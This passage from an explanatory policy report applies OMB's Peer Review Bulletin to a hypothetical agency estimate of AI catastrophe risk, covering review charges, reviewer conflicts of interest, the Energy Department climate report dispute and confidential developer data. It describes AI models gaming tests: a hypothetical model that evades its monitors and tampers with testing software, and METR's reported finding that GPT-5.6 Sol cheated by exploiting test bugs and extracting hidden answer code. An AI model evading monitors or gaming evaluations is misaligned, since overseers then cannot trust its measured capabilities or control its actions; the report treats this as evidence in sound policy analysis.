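OMB's first draft, of September 2003, would have had agencies tell OMB in advance which studies might need peer review and how they would conduct it. It would also have barred scientists from reviewing the work of any agency that gave them research grants. That rule would have excluded many university scientists but not those who worked for regulated companies. Critics feared that OMB or regulated companies would control peer review, and the Congressional Research Service reports that some thought the real purpose of such proposals was to delay regulation.

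After receiving 187 comments, OMB issued a revised draft in April 2004 that dropped the ban on grant recipients and gave agencies more say over what to review and how. Some commenters thought the changes did not go far enough, while others thought OMB had significantly weakened the Bulletin. The final version, issued that December, added requirements that agencies name the reviewers and report annually to OIRA. OMB kept the power to approve alternatives to the standard procedures.

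### The public agenda and the review plan

The agency first adds the report to its peer review agenda, a public web page that it must update at least every six months. OMB requires each entry to have a plan that describes the report and gives its likely tier, the timing of the review, the approximate number of reviewers and the fields they should come from. The plan also states whether the reviewers will write separate letters or meet as a panel, who will select them, and whether the public can nominate reviewers or comment on the draft.

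The plan for the hypothetical report might propose a panel of four to ten experts in machine learning, expert elicitation, statistics, disasters and regulatory economics. An AI company might comment that none of these fields covers how companies test their models, and the agency could still add someone with that expertise.

OMB advises agencies to have reviewers examine the choice of data and models before they spend time and money on the analysis. If the work is critical to a rule, the review should also come before the agency announces its regulatory options, while it can still easily change them.

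The hypothetical agency should therefore hold two reviews. The first, before the expert interviews, would cover the questions, the recruitment plan and the formula for combining answers. The second would cover the draft report. Some reviewers of EPA's study of fine particles wanted more skeptical experts on the panel, but EPA's contractor had already finished the interviews.

### Writing the charge

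The *charge* is the written instructions that tell reviewers what to examine. OMB tells agencies to write it before they choose the reviewers. It recommends including both specific technical questions and a request for a broad evaluation of the report. Reviewers should check that the agency has identified the uncertainties and made clear how they affect the conclusions. They can also help separate scientific facts from professional judgments and advise on whether those judgments are reasonable.

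The agency must leave policy questions out of the charge. OMB's examples are how much uncertainty is acceptable and how much precaution an analysis should include.

The agency could put these questions to reviewers of its draft:

1. Did all ten experts answer the same question? Please consider whether they understood "catastrophe" in the same way, and whether another reasonable wording might have produced substantially different answers.
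2. Do the ten experts fairly represent the relevant fields and the range of informed opinion? What, if anything, can the agency infer about the 30 people who declined to take part?
3. The draft uses the median answer, 3.5 percent, as its central estimate and also reports the mean, about 10 percent. Are both calculations correct, and is each suitable for the way the agency uses it?
4. Which assumptions affect the estimated benefits most? Does the range of $18 million to $12 billion a year account for them adequately, given that the agency fixed the loss at $100 trillion and treated its errors as independent?
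5. Does the evidence support the statement that ten experts gave a median answer of 3.5 percent? Does it support the statement that the probability of catastrophe is 3.5 percent? Please identify any passage that presents a judgment as a fact.
6. What are the draft's main strengths and weaknesses, and what research would do most to reduce the uncertainty?

The agency would also instruct reviewers not to advise on whether the government should require testing or how much risk is acceptable. The question "Is 3.5 percent high enough to justify the rule?" would be improper because the answer depends on how much cost people should bear to avoid a risk.

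Question 3 comes closest to policy. A reviewer could properly write that a calculation of expected benefits should use the mean if each expert is equally credible. If she wrote that the agency should use the mean because it is better to be safe, she would be advising the agency on how cautious to be. The definition of catastrophe raises a similar problem. Reviewers can judge whether the experts understood the threshold of 10 million deaths, but choosing that threshold is partly a decision about which harms the government should focus on.

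Question 5 may be the most useful to the agency because the answer would help it decide whether to adopt the figure as its own or publish only the survey result.

### Letters or a panel

Reviewers can write individual letters or meet as a panel. OMB considers letters faster, and more suitable when a draft covers one discipline or when early disclosure to a public panel could cause harm. It prefers panels when time and money allow, because members deliberate and learn from one another. For complex drafts that are novel or precedent-setting, it also describes a longer process of confidential letters, then public comment, then a panel.

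The longer process suits the hypothetical report. A specialist in elicitation might not notice that a question misdescribes how companies train models, and a machine learning researcher might not know why the choice of formula matters. On a panel, they could explain these problems to each other. Asking for letters first would record each reviewer's views before they heard from the others, making it harder for one confident member to sway the group.

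### What reviewers and the public see

Under Section III, the agency must give reviewers enough information to understand the data, methods and assumptions behind its main conclusions. OMB notes that this makes the review more rigorous than at some journals, whose reviewers often cannot see the underlying data or models. The hypothetical agency should provide the experts' answers and written reasons, the recruitment records and the program that calculates the benefits. Reviewers who saw only the median estimate could not answer most of the questions in the charge. The agency must also tell reviewers about the applicable standards of objectivity and reproducibility.

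Whenever feasible and appropriate, the agency must release the draft of a highly influential assessment for public comment during the review and hold a meeting where the public can address the reviewers on scientific issues. An AI company could use the meeting to present the results of its own expert panel. The agency should also send reviewers the written comments that raise significant scientific points, early enough to be useful. It must set time limits so that the process does not take too long.

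Public comment cannot replace peer review. OMB's reasons are that the people who know most about a subject may not file comments and that nothing ensures that commenters are qualified and impartial.

### The report, the response and the certification

The reviewers' report must contain either each reviewer's comments word for word or the views of the group, including any dissent. The agency must publish the reviewers' names and affiliations but does not have to reveal who made which comment. OMB described this as a compromise between public confidence and candor. The agency must tell reviewers beforehand how much it will disclose.

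For a highly influential assessment, the agency must also publish a written response stating whether it agrees with the reviewers, what it has done or will do about their comments, and why it believes those actions address their main concerns. It does not have to follow their advice, because OMB leaves final decisions to officials. If every reviewer preferred the mean to the median, the agency could keep the median, but it would have to explain why in public.

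The agency must discuss the reviewers' report in the preamble to the testing rule. It must also include in the administrative record, the file of material behind the rule, a certification explaining how it complied with the Bulletin and the information quality guidelines. If the agency had not published the charge or had ignored part of the report, the official preparing the certification would have to either disclose that or omit it.

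The table shows which of these duties apply to all influential scientific information and which apply only to highly influential assessments.

| Stage | Section II: all influential scientific information | Section III: added for highly influential assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier reviews | No new review if an earlier one was adequate | A review that meets Section III, unless the material is a principal finding of a National Academy of Sciences report |
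| Form | Letters, a panel or another suitable method | No fixed form, but a public meeting with the reviewers where feasible |
| Reviewers | Qualified people with a range of scientific views who did not help produce the draft | Almost never the agency's own scientists, and no repeated use of the same person unless essential |
| Information | The quality standards that apply | Enough background to understand the data, methods and assumptions |
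| Public comment | At the agency's discretion | On the draft during the review, where feasible and appropriate |
| Reviewers' report | Comments or group views, with names and affiliations | The charge, and each reviewer's credentials and experience |
| Agency's response | Optional, but public if the agency writes one | Required, with reasons |

### What a completed review is worth

Under OMB's 2002 guidelines, an agency's information is presumed objective if it has undergone independent peer review, and a challenger can rebut that presumption only with a persuasive showing. According to the Congressional Research Service, OIRA's administrator also promised in 2001 to give "a measure of deference" to regulatory analyses that had gone through independent, external review.

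Under the presumption, the challenger has to make the case. Suppose an AI company complains that the agency's panel was biased. If the company offers only its own opinion of the ten experts, the agency can point to the reviewers' answer to question 2 of the charge. The company would have a much better case if it found emails, never shown to the reviewers, in which the agency rejected qualified nominees for thinking the risk was below 1 percent. Those emails would undermine the review as well as the estimate.

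OMB considers a peer review complete once the agency has considered and addressed the reviewers' comments, so an agency could claim the presumption even after harsh criticism. But the reviewers' report would be public, and a challenger could quote it for much of the persuasive showing needed to rebut the presumption.

#### Why journal review may not be enough

Publishing the elicitation in a journal is not enough on its own to let an agency skip further review. OMB accepts that journal review may be adequate for influential information, but warns that its intensity varies greatly and that reviewers may not have considered questions that matter to the agency, such as how uncertain a finding is.

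A journal's reviewers might approve an article reporting that ten experts gave a median of 3.5 percent, since that claim is modest and easy to check. They would not have considered whether an agency could multiply the figure by $100 trillion to justify a rule. For a highly influential assessment, the agency needs a review that meets Section III even if a journal has already reviewed the article.

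#### Reviewing the report again after major changes

OMB's 2019 memorandum called for a second peer review when influential information changes significantly after the first. Otherwise an agency could publish an analysis that differs significantly from the one reviewers approved.

OMB did not set a numerical threshold for a significant change. Correcting a misprint would not be significant, but replacing the median with the mean probably would be, even though both figures were in the reviewed draft, because the estimated benefits would then exceed the cost of the rule. The agency could save time by sending only the changed sections back to the same reviewers.

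### The National Academy of Sciences, other routes and waivers

An agency can replace the procedures in Sections II and III in three ways. OMB lets it:

- rely on the principal findings, conclusions and recommendations of a National Academy of Sciences report;
- ask the Academy to review the agency's draft;
- use another procedure that OIRA's administrator approves after consulting the White House science office.

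Relying on an Academy report would help only if it contained the finding the agency needed. Suppose an Academy committee concluded that experts disagree too much for anyone to defend a single probability of AI catastrophe. The agency could repeat that conclusion without further review, but it could not cite the report as support for a probability of 3.5 percent. Asking the Academy to review the draft would probably be the most credible choice, because its procedures are generally rigorous and it recruits some reviewers with strong opinions to test a report's balance.

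OMB gives the National Institutes of Health's process for producing scientific guidance as an example of an alternative procedure. Outside scientists write a paper, a separate outside council makes recommendations on it, and the agency decides what to adopt. The hypothetical agency could do the same, with an independent group running the elicitation and a separate council judging it. But the agency would need OIRA's approval, which gives OMB some of the influence that critics of the 2003 draft feared.

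An unavoidable legal deadline can justify waiving or postponing the review, but OMB is stricter about deadlines that agencies accept when settling lawsuits. If an advocacy group sued the hypothetical agency, and the agency agreed in a consent decree to publish its estimate within six months, that deadline would not ordinarily justify a waiver, because the agency should have negotiated enough time for peer review. The agency must list any waived or postponed review on the public agenda and count it in its annual report to OIRA.

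### The Energy Department's climate report

An agency used disputed science from the Energy Department's 2025 report on greenhouse gases in a rulemaking before outside reviewers had examined it. Energy Secretary Chris Wright assembled five scientists, known as the Climate Working Group, to write the report. The Department of Energy (2025) announced it on July 29 as a critical assessment of the "conventional narrative on climate change."

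By then EPA was already using the group's work. *Regulatory Reset*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that one of EPA's arguments for rescinding its finding on greenhouse gases relied heavily on a draft the group had given Wright in May. EPA's proposal cited the group's report at least 16 times, according to *DOE scientists blasted climate report ordered up by boss* (Waldman, 2026).

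#### How the department reviewed it

Eight Energy Department employees reviewed the first draft, and emails released in a lawsuit revealed their comments. Waldman reports that one called the draft misleading for discussing how climate change could boost plant growth without mentioning the drawbacks. Another described the draft's criticism of climate models as "unjustified (and at worst a biased) judgement." Travis Fisher, a department adviser who helped organize the report, told the authors by email that he expected them to reject most of the comments.

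Ross McKitrick, one of the authors, told Waldman that they had gone through all the comments carefully and revised the draft. Another author, Steve Koonin, called the report "peer-reviewed" in the Wall Street Journal. People other than the authors had read and criticized it, so it was peer-reviewed in the ordinary sense. But the report was plainly controversial enough to need a Section III review, and an internal review would not qualify because Section III bars the agency's own scientists in all but rare cases. Even Section II requires the agency to name its reviewers and publish their report. As of February 2026, the department had not publicly named the eight reviewers. A written response to the comments would also have let readers check McKitrick's account against Fisher's email.

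#### What critics and defenders said

More than 85 climate scientists published their own review of the Department of Energy's climate report, according to Inside Climate News' *Dozens of Scientists Call DOE Climate Report 'Fundamentally Incorrect'*. They said the report's evidence was chosen selectively and declared the report unfit for policymaking. They also noted that OMB's rules called for a peer review that had not taken place. Robert Kopp of Rutgers University said in The Guardian's *Trump team's contentious climate report makes a mockery of science* (2025) that scientists had organized a review in less than a month because the department was not going to do so.

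The scientists had the expertise, but their review was not a substitute for the one OMB requires because they selected themselves and worked without a charge, and Kopp had complained that the report misrepresented his own research. To answer them, the department could have asked the National Academy of Sciences to choose reviewers.

The Institute for Energy Research defended the report in its *Comment on the Department of Energy's Critical Review* (2025), calling it "a welcome synthesis of climate science." The Department of Energy (2025) described the report as a draft in its request for comments, and Fisher told New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) that the department would correct any errors. Inviting corrections is reasonable for a draft, but it does little to justify using that draft in a proposed rule, since EPA had already announced its position and OMB does not accept public comment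 as peer review.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the authors had kept out of policy. Roy Spencer, another of the five, told Waldman that officials had asked the group to address science and had put no pressure on its conclusions. He pointed out that governments use the United Nations' climate assessments in the same way. That comparison is partly fair, since a report can be sound even if officials want to use it. But in April 2025 Spencer had written to the group that he hoped their work would raise enough doubt to "call into question" EPA's original reasoning. Reviewers with a clear charge could have checked whether that aim had affected the choice of evidence.

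#### How the lawsuit ended

Two advocacy groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued in August 2025, mainly under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which sets rules on openness and balance for outside groups that advise agencies. The Environmental Defense Fund (2025) alleged in the complaint that the department had chosen all five members for their skepticism of climate science. The Act gave the plaintiffs a way to obtain the group's records, unlike the Peer Review Bulletin, which creates no rights enforceable in court.

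Wright disbanded the group in a letter of September 3 (NPR, 2025). Two weeks later Judge William Young refused to order the immediate release of its records, but he rejected the government's argument that the group was exempt from the Act because it had only exchanged facts or information with an official. By December the government's lawyer had told him that the government was "not contesting the merits" of the case against the department, according to E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*. Young ordered the department to hand over the records and, in January 2026, to disclose the names of the employees who had commented on the draft. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* explains that he considered the reviewers' interest in privacy weaker than the public's interest in accountability.

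On January 30, Young entered a judgment declaring that the group had not been exempt from the Act. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration's Secret "Climate Working Group" Violated Federal Law* (2026) quotes his statement that the violations "are now established as a matter of law." But he found that releasing the records had remedied the harm to the plaintiffs, and he dismissed EPA from the case because he found no persuasive evidence that it had broken the Act. The Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* lists no appeal or other filing after the judgment, although the Clearinghouse still describes the case as ongoing.

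Young did not rule on whether the report's science was right or whether its peer review met OMB's standards. EPA said in a footnote to its final rule that it did not rely on the report because of concerns commenters had raised, according to E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*. *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding* (Lotshaw, 2026) reports that on October 5, 2026, a federal appeals panel refused to suspend the rule while a challenge by young plaintiffs continues.

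The hypothetical agency would face a similar legal risk if it brought its ten experts together to agree on a probability and recommend what to do about it. The experts would look much less like an advisory committee if the agency interviewed them separately and asked only for their own estimates. A review panel that gave the agency joint advice could also fall under the Act, so the agency's lawyers should determine whether it does before the panel meets.

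## Choosing reviewers without disqualifying conflicts

Many of the people who know most about advanced AI systems work for the companies that the hypothetical rule would regulate, own shares in them, or receive grants from charities that want more regulation. The agency has to decide which of these ties should keep someone off the panel reviewing its report. OMB's Peer Review Bulletin has four tests for reviewers: expertise, balance, independence and conflicts of interest.

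### The four tests

OMB treats expertise as the most important factor in choosing reviewers. A draft that covers several fields needs reviewers from each, and OMB considers statisticians essential for reviewing models because they can audit the calculations.

*Balance* refers to scientific perspectives, not to political or commercial interests. For example, a researcher who thinks current training methods could produce uncontrollable systems would balance one who thinks they couldn't, but an AI company's lobbyist would not balance an anti-AI campaigner.

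*Independence* means that the reviewer did not help produce the draft, which should rule out the ten experts who supplied the probabilities. It also means independence from the agency. A consulting contract with the agency or a study designed jointly with its staff can raise doubts about this.

Competitive research grants from the agency usually don't raise doubts about a reviewer's independence. When a scientist proposes her own project and other scientists judge the proposal, the agency has little influence over her research. Suppose a university statistician won $400,000 from the agency in an open competition for a project on rare events. She could still review the AI report. If the agency had instead hired her to design its tests for AI models, even for $40,000, she would be a doubtful choice.

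To check for *conflicts of interest*, the agency examines each candidate's investments, employers, consulting income, grants and work as an expert witness. Because the hypothetical report supports a regulation, the agency must also examine financial ties to regulated companies, other stakeholders and the agency itself. Federal ethics rules govern reviewers who are federal employees, including outsiders the agency hires temporarily for the review. For everyone else, the agency must "adopt or adapt" the policy the National Academy of Sciences uses for its own committees.

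### The National Academies' policy

That policy has changed since OMB wrote the Bulletin. OMB cited the National Academies' *Policy on Committee Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2003), and at least one agency attached this version to its disclosure form for outside reviewers. Taylor recounts in *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy* that the Academies later began revising their rules after revelations that committee members had not disclosed industry ties. The current version appears to be the *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* (2021). OMB also refers agencies to the Academies' "prevailing practices," which suggests that they should use the current version rather than the 2003 one.

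OMB, following the Academy, defines a *conflict of interest* as a financial or other interest that could impair a reviewer's objectivity or create an unfair competitive advantage. A *bias* is a view the reviewer already holds. An accountant at an AI company who has never thought about catastrophe has only a conflict of interest, while a retired philosopher who has argued for years that AI will probably kill everyone has only a bias.

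The National Academies would normally exclude the accountant. They could appoint the philosopher if he were open to changing his mind, though they might also need a member with contrasting views. The hypothetical agency could test this by asking him what evidence would lead him to lower his estimate.

Under the 2021 policy, a person has a financial conflict if the committee's work could directly and predictably affect either of the following:

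- a financial interest, such as shares or a patent, that belongs to her, her spouse or partner, or a dependent child;
- the finances of an organization that currently employs her, pays her for advice, has her as a director or expert witness, or supports her research.

Research support doesn't count as a conflict if the funder awards it on merit and places no restrictions on the research or its publication. The Academies also ignore diversified funds and any asset worth less than $15,000, but they set no minimum for income. A reviewer can therefore hold $14,000 of shares in an AI developer without a conflict, but a $500 fee for current consulting work there creates one.

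A job or consulting contract that ended within the past five years requires only disclosure. A consultant could finish working for an AI developer on Friday, disclose the work, and join the panel on Monday. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, objected to the policy within months, arguing that people with potentially problematic interests could still serve (POGO 2021).

The Academies accept a conflict only if it is unavoidable, meaning that they could not find anyone else with the required expertise who is available and has no conflict. They must then disclose it when they form the committee, on their website and in the report. OMB is more lenient about publicity and tells agencies to "consider" disclosing such conflicts publicly. It also tells them to warn the reviewer of any disclosure when they recruit her. Agencies must tell OIRA each year about any reviewer they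 appointed under an exception.

### Six candidates for the panel

Suppose the hypothetical agency is considering six people, all with relevant expertise.

| Candidate | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Employee of an AI developer who owns shares in it | Cannot serve |
| Former employee who still holds shares | Cannot serve unless she sells them or they are worth less than $15,000 |
| Academic with a grant from a charity concerned about AI risk | Can serve, with disclosure |
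| Academic with a grant from an AI developer | Depends on the terms of the grant |
| Scientist at the agency | Cannot serve |
| Forecaster who has published a probability of 20 percent | Can serve, with disclosure and a reviewer who holds a different view |

The employee has two conflicts, her job and her shares. The testing rule would cost her employer about $60 million a year, and her review could help decide whether the agency adopts it. She has a conflict whether she might oppose the rule to save her employer money or support it because smaller rivals could hardly afford to comply. The agency would also struggle to call her conflict unavoidable, because if it only needs to know how her company tests unreleased models, she can brief the panel without joining it.

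Leaving the company removed the former employee's first conflict but not the second. If she owns 100 shares worth $200 each, her $20,000 stake disqualifies her. If the price fell to $140, her $14,000 stake would no longer disqualify her, even though she would still gain if the company did well. The agency could avoid this problem by requiring her to sell all her shares first, which may be difficult if the company is private. The agency should also ask whether she has promised not to criticize her former employer, because such a promise could prevent her from writing an honest review even though it isn't a financial interest.

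The charity that funds the first academic normally has no money at stake in the rule, so its grant is not a financial conflict. If the charity has taken a public position on AI catastrophe, the agency must disclose the grant unless the charity awarded it on merit and without restrictions. Disclosing the grant would be wise in any case. The agency shouldn't assume that the money changed the academic's views. But a charity worried about AI may prefer to fund people who already share its concern, so the panel may need someone more skeptical.

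The academic with industry funding can serve if outside scientists ranked the applications and the developer has no say over her methods or publications, but not if the developer can veto publication. Free computing time and early access to models are harder to classify. A company that can withdraw them after an unwelcome result has some control over her research, even without a contractual veto, so the agency should probably treat them as restricted support.

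AI companies might object that their grants can disqualify a reviewer while a charity's grants usually can't. The difference is defensible because the rule would impose costs on the companies. But a charity may raise more money when people are frightened of AI, and the policy doesn't clearly cover that interest.

Section III of the Bulletin bars an agency's own scientists from reviewing its report. OMB allows an exception only for a scientist at a different agency in the same cabinet department. That scientist must have essential expertise that the publishing agency cannot find elsewhere, and must not have a management or policy role. The department's secretary or deputy secretary must approve the appointment in writing. If the National Institute of Standards and Technology published the report, a statistician at NOAA could qualify in principle, since both belong to the Commerce Department.

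The forecaster's published estimate of 20 percent amounts to a bias at most. The agency must disclose that she published it, but excluding everyone who has published an estimate would remove many of the people who have thought hardest about the question. She would be a poor choice if the report cited her estimate as evidence, because she would be reviewing her own work. A large bet on whether the government will adopt the rule would also give her a financial conflict of interest.

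These tests apply to reviewers, not to the ten experts who answer the agency's questions. The developer's employee could still be one of those ten if the agency disclosed her job and shareholdings beside her answer. If the answers are anonymous, the agency would instead have to describe the whole panel's ties.

### How common these ties are

Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers on language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. About 28 percent had at least one author affiliated with a company, and in 2024 more than a third did. These figures don't give the share of researchers with company ties, because a paper counts even if only one of its authors works for a company. Fewer than 3 percent of the papers had only industry authors.

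Acknowledged funding is less common. Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found that about 10 percent of papers at leading AI conferences from 2018 to 2022 credited industry funding, while 51 percent credited public or nonprofit funders. They treat these figures as lower bounds because they count only funding that papers acknowledge. They also cite an earlier study of work on AI's ethical and social implications, which found that 59 percent of papers had at least one author with financial ties to large technology companies.

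None of these figures measures share ownership in AI developers, the tie that would most clearly disqualify a reviewer. The agency also cannot rely on published disclosures. Bosten and Kleinberg note that the main association for language-processing research does not require authors to declare conflicts at its conferences. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticizes a paper on AI policy in which five of the seventeen authors did not disclose ties to companies, including a vice president's post at Meta. According to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), researchers generally know they should report payments and stocks, but disagree about whether to declare past funding, special access to data or collaboration. The agency's form should therefore ask about each of these by name.

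Evidence that such ties change results comes mostly from other fields. Bosten and Kleinberg cite a review of nutrition research in which studies funded entirely by industry were about seven times as likely to reach favorable conclusions as studies without industry funding. One can reasonably expect some effect in AI research, but can't infer its size from the nutrition figure.

### Who pays for the surveys and forecasts

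One grantmaker, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), provides much of the money behind the best-known estimates of AI risk. Along with the Survival and Flourishing Fund, it paid for the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The grant for the second survey was $345,000, according to Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

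The same grantmaker funds the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting studies on AI. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* describes a grant of $1,071,000 for a panel of AI experts, and its *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* (2025) lists another $10,080,000. The panel includes industry leaders, according to the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), so some forecasters probably also have ties to AI companies.

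This does not show that the estimates are biased. A funder can influence which questions researchers study without influencing the answers, and Grace and colleagues published their questions and anonymized data for others to check. But an agency that cited the survey and the forecasting panel as two independent sources should disclose that they share a major funder. It should also avoid filling a review panel with that funder's grantees, even if each grantee could serve individually.

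Charity money may also be getting harder to distinguish from industry money. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that planned share offerings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create an estimated $370 billion in philanthropic assets, and that Coefficient Giving is expected to be one of the two main channels for it. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes employees' plans to donate their equity. TNW, a technology news site, argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the market value of the companies being scrutinized.

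Under the Academies' policy, the result would depend on what the charity owns. If it held $1 billion of shares in an AI developer, it would have a financial interest in the testing rule, and its grants would create conflicts unless it awarded them on merit and without restrictions. If it only hoped for donations from the developer's employees, the rule's effect on its income would probably be too indirect to count.

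Designers of outside monitoring bodies for AI face the same difficulty. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) proposes an institution that would look for signs of AI systems escaping control, and recommends funding it mainly with philanthropic money that is fully independent of the developers it monitors. That would be stricter than the Academies' rule, which allows unrestricted company grants. The proposal also acknowledges that AI safety philanthropists have their own assumptions about the risk, which could affect what the institution monitors and how it presents its findings.

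### Whether a qualified panel could be free of ties

The evidence suggests that some qualified reviewers have no financial ties to large technology companies, so an agency need not disregard ties when it appoints reviewers. Even if the 59 percent figure applied to individual researchers, an assumption that probably overstates the problem, about 25 people in a pool of 60 candidates would have no such ties. If one in four of them agreed to serve, the agency would have about six people to choose from.

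The agency may need only two machine learning researchers. On a panel of eight, they could sit with two specialists in expert elicitation, two statisticians, a disaster researcher and a regulatory economist. The other six could answer most of the questions in the charge without a career in AI. They would be less able to judge whether an AI system could plausibly evade its overseers, so the agency could not fill the whole panel with reviewers like them.

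The claim is more convincing for people who know how companies build and test their most advanced models. Few outsiders know this, so the agency might have to accept a reviewer with a conflict to get that expertise. But the unavoidable-conflict test applies separately to each person and kind of expertise. A shortage of people who understand unreleased models would not justify appointing a statistician with shares in an AI company.

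Replacing a reviewer who has a conflict of interest is a stronger remedy than disclosing the conflict or balancing the panel. Readers who learn that a reviewer owns shares still can't tell how the shares affected her review. Adding a skeptical reviewer can offset another reviewer's prior view, but adding a second reviewer with a financial interest only adds another conflict.

The agency could also pay an outside organization to choose the reviewers and manage the review, as OMB allows. This would make it harder for officials to pick people who already agreed with the 3.5 percent figure. The organization could still favor the agency, so the agency should publish the selection criteria and give up any right to veto reviewers. OMB suggests scientific societies, nonprofits and specialist firms, and notes that the Energy Department has used the American Society of Mechanical Engineers to identify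 reviewers. For the AI report, a society of statisticians or risk analysts would probably be a better choice than one of AI researchers, since Gnewuch and colleagues point out that many AI conferences still rely on money from large technology companies.

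## Using confidential data from AI developers

Some of the best evidence about advanced AI systems is in their developers' unpublished test results. An agency that uses these results may have to keep them secret, which would prevent outsiders from checking its estimate in the usual way.

Suppose the agency builds its 3.5 percent figure from the three steps used earlier: a 50 percent chance that companies build a dangerous system, a 20 percent chance that the system escapes control, and a 35 percent chance that people fail to stop it. The 20 percent comes from an AI developer's 1,000 tests of an unreleased model, which evaded its monitors in 200 of them. The developer shares the results on condition that the agency keeps the records confidential. The agency would have to defend separately the large assumption that the laboratory rate equals the chance of a real escape.

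### What OMB requires instead of publication

Under the Office of Management and Budget's 2002 guidelines, the objectivity standard "does not override other compelling interests" such as privacy, trade secrets and intellectual property. When one of these interests prevents an agency from releasing the data or methods behind influential information, the agency must:

- apply "especially rigorous robustness checks" to its results;
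- document which checks it carried out;
- disclose, in all cases, the specific data sources, quantitative methods and assumptions it used.

A robustness check tests whether a result changes when the method or an assumption changes. OMB lets each agency decide which checks to use and how much detail to record, so "especially rigorous" has no fixed meaning.

The duty to disclose sources and methods is firmer, and it could cause conflict with developers. OMB generally requires agencies to identify sources only as far as confidentiality allows, but when influential information relies on confidential data, they must disclose the "specific data sources" in all cases. The hypothetical agency therefore probably couldn't attribute the 20 percent to "a leading AI company." It would also have to explain how the developer decided which runs counted as evasions. If the developer insisted on keeping its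 name or its scoring rule secret, the agency should not use the results in an influential report.

### How scoring can change the result

Suppose that in another 100 of the 1,000 runs, the model tampered with the testing software, so those runs ended with the model neither evading its monitors nor being caught by them. The developer counted these runs as failures to evade. The agency can check how much that choice matters by recalculating its estimate under the two obvious alternatives, keeping the $100 trillion loss and the effect of testing the same.

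| Treatment of the 100 runs | Evasion rate | Probability of catastrophe | Annual benefits of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures to evade | 20% | 3.5% | $470 million |
| Leave out | 22% | 3.9% | $520 million |
| Count as evasions | 30% | 5.25% | $700 million |

Testing costs $600 million a year, so the rule's benefits exceed its costs under only one of the three scoring rules. Readers can see this from the table without access to the test records.

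A real evaluation was far more sensitive to the same kind of choice. In June 2026 METR, an organization that tests AI models, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wanted to measure the model's *50 percent time horizon*. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains this as how long people take to do tasks that a model can complete half the time. Most of the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day.

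The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) reported three results:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | About 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
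| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. The confidence interval for METR's usual rule excludes both other estimates because it reflects only the uncertainty that remains after the scoring rule is chosen. An agency that published "11 hours, with a range of 5 to 40" would mislead its readers even though the calculation was correct. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating isn't neutral either, because it removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

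METR concluded that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based this judgment on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The hypothetical agency could also rely on other evidence if a robustness check discredited its number, but it would have to disclose that it had done so and check that evidence too.

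The terms of METR's access also matter to anyone who relies on its work. OpenAI gave METR a version of the model without its usual safeguards and let it read the model's raw reasoning. In return, METR signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. METR understood that they would check only for confidential material, and reported that it changed no conclusions as a result. But it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, and it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An agency citing the results should repeat that warning.

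METR's August 2026 review of an incident at OpenAI is another example of outside access to a developer's private records. The public can learn things from such reviews without relying on the company's word, but readers still have to trust the reviewer's account of records they cannot see.

### The Health Effects Institute's reanalysis

OMB also described a stronger check, in which a qualified outsider repeats the analysis under the original analysts' confidentiality terms. It cited the Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000), which examined the two air pollution studies that most of EPA's experts later drew on.

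The Harvard study followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found that death rates were 26 percent higher in the most polluted of six cities than in the least polluted. The American Cancer Society study covered 552,138 adults in 154 cities. In the 50 cities with data on fine particles, it found that death rates were 17 percent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. EPA used both studies to support new air quality standards in 1997. Industry representatives and members of Congress demanded the underlying data, but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality.

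Harvard and the Society asked the Institute to organize an independent reanalysis. The Institute was a plausible referee because it typically received half its money from EPA and half from companies that made or sold vehicles and engines.

#### Who had access

The Institute appointed a panel of nine experts to choose a team from 13 applicants. The panel checked whether applicants had done research to support a position on the air quality standards, worked closely with the original researchers, or helped write EPA's review of the science. It selected a group of scientists led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

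Under an agreement signed in March 1998, the original researchers kept ownership of their data, and the team could not share them without written consent. The team also had to set up a secure computing facility and, at the end, return the data or dispose of them in a way the original researchers and the Institute had accepted. The original researchers explained their work and could publish comments on the results, but they took no part in the reanalysis. The Institute promised to describe all methods, analyses and results publicly, except for the confidential data.

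#### What the team found

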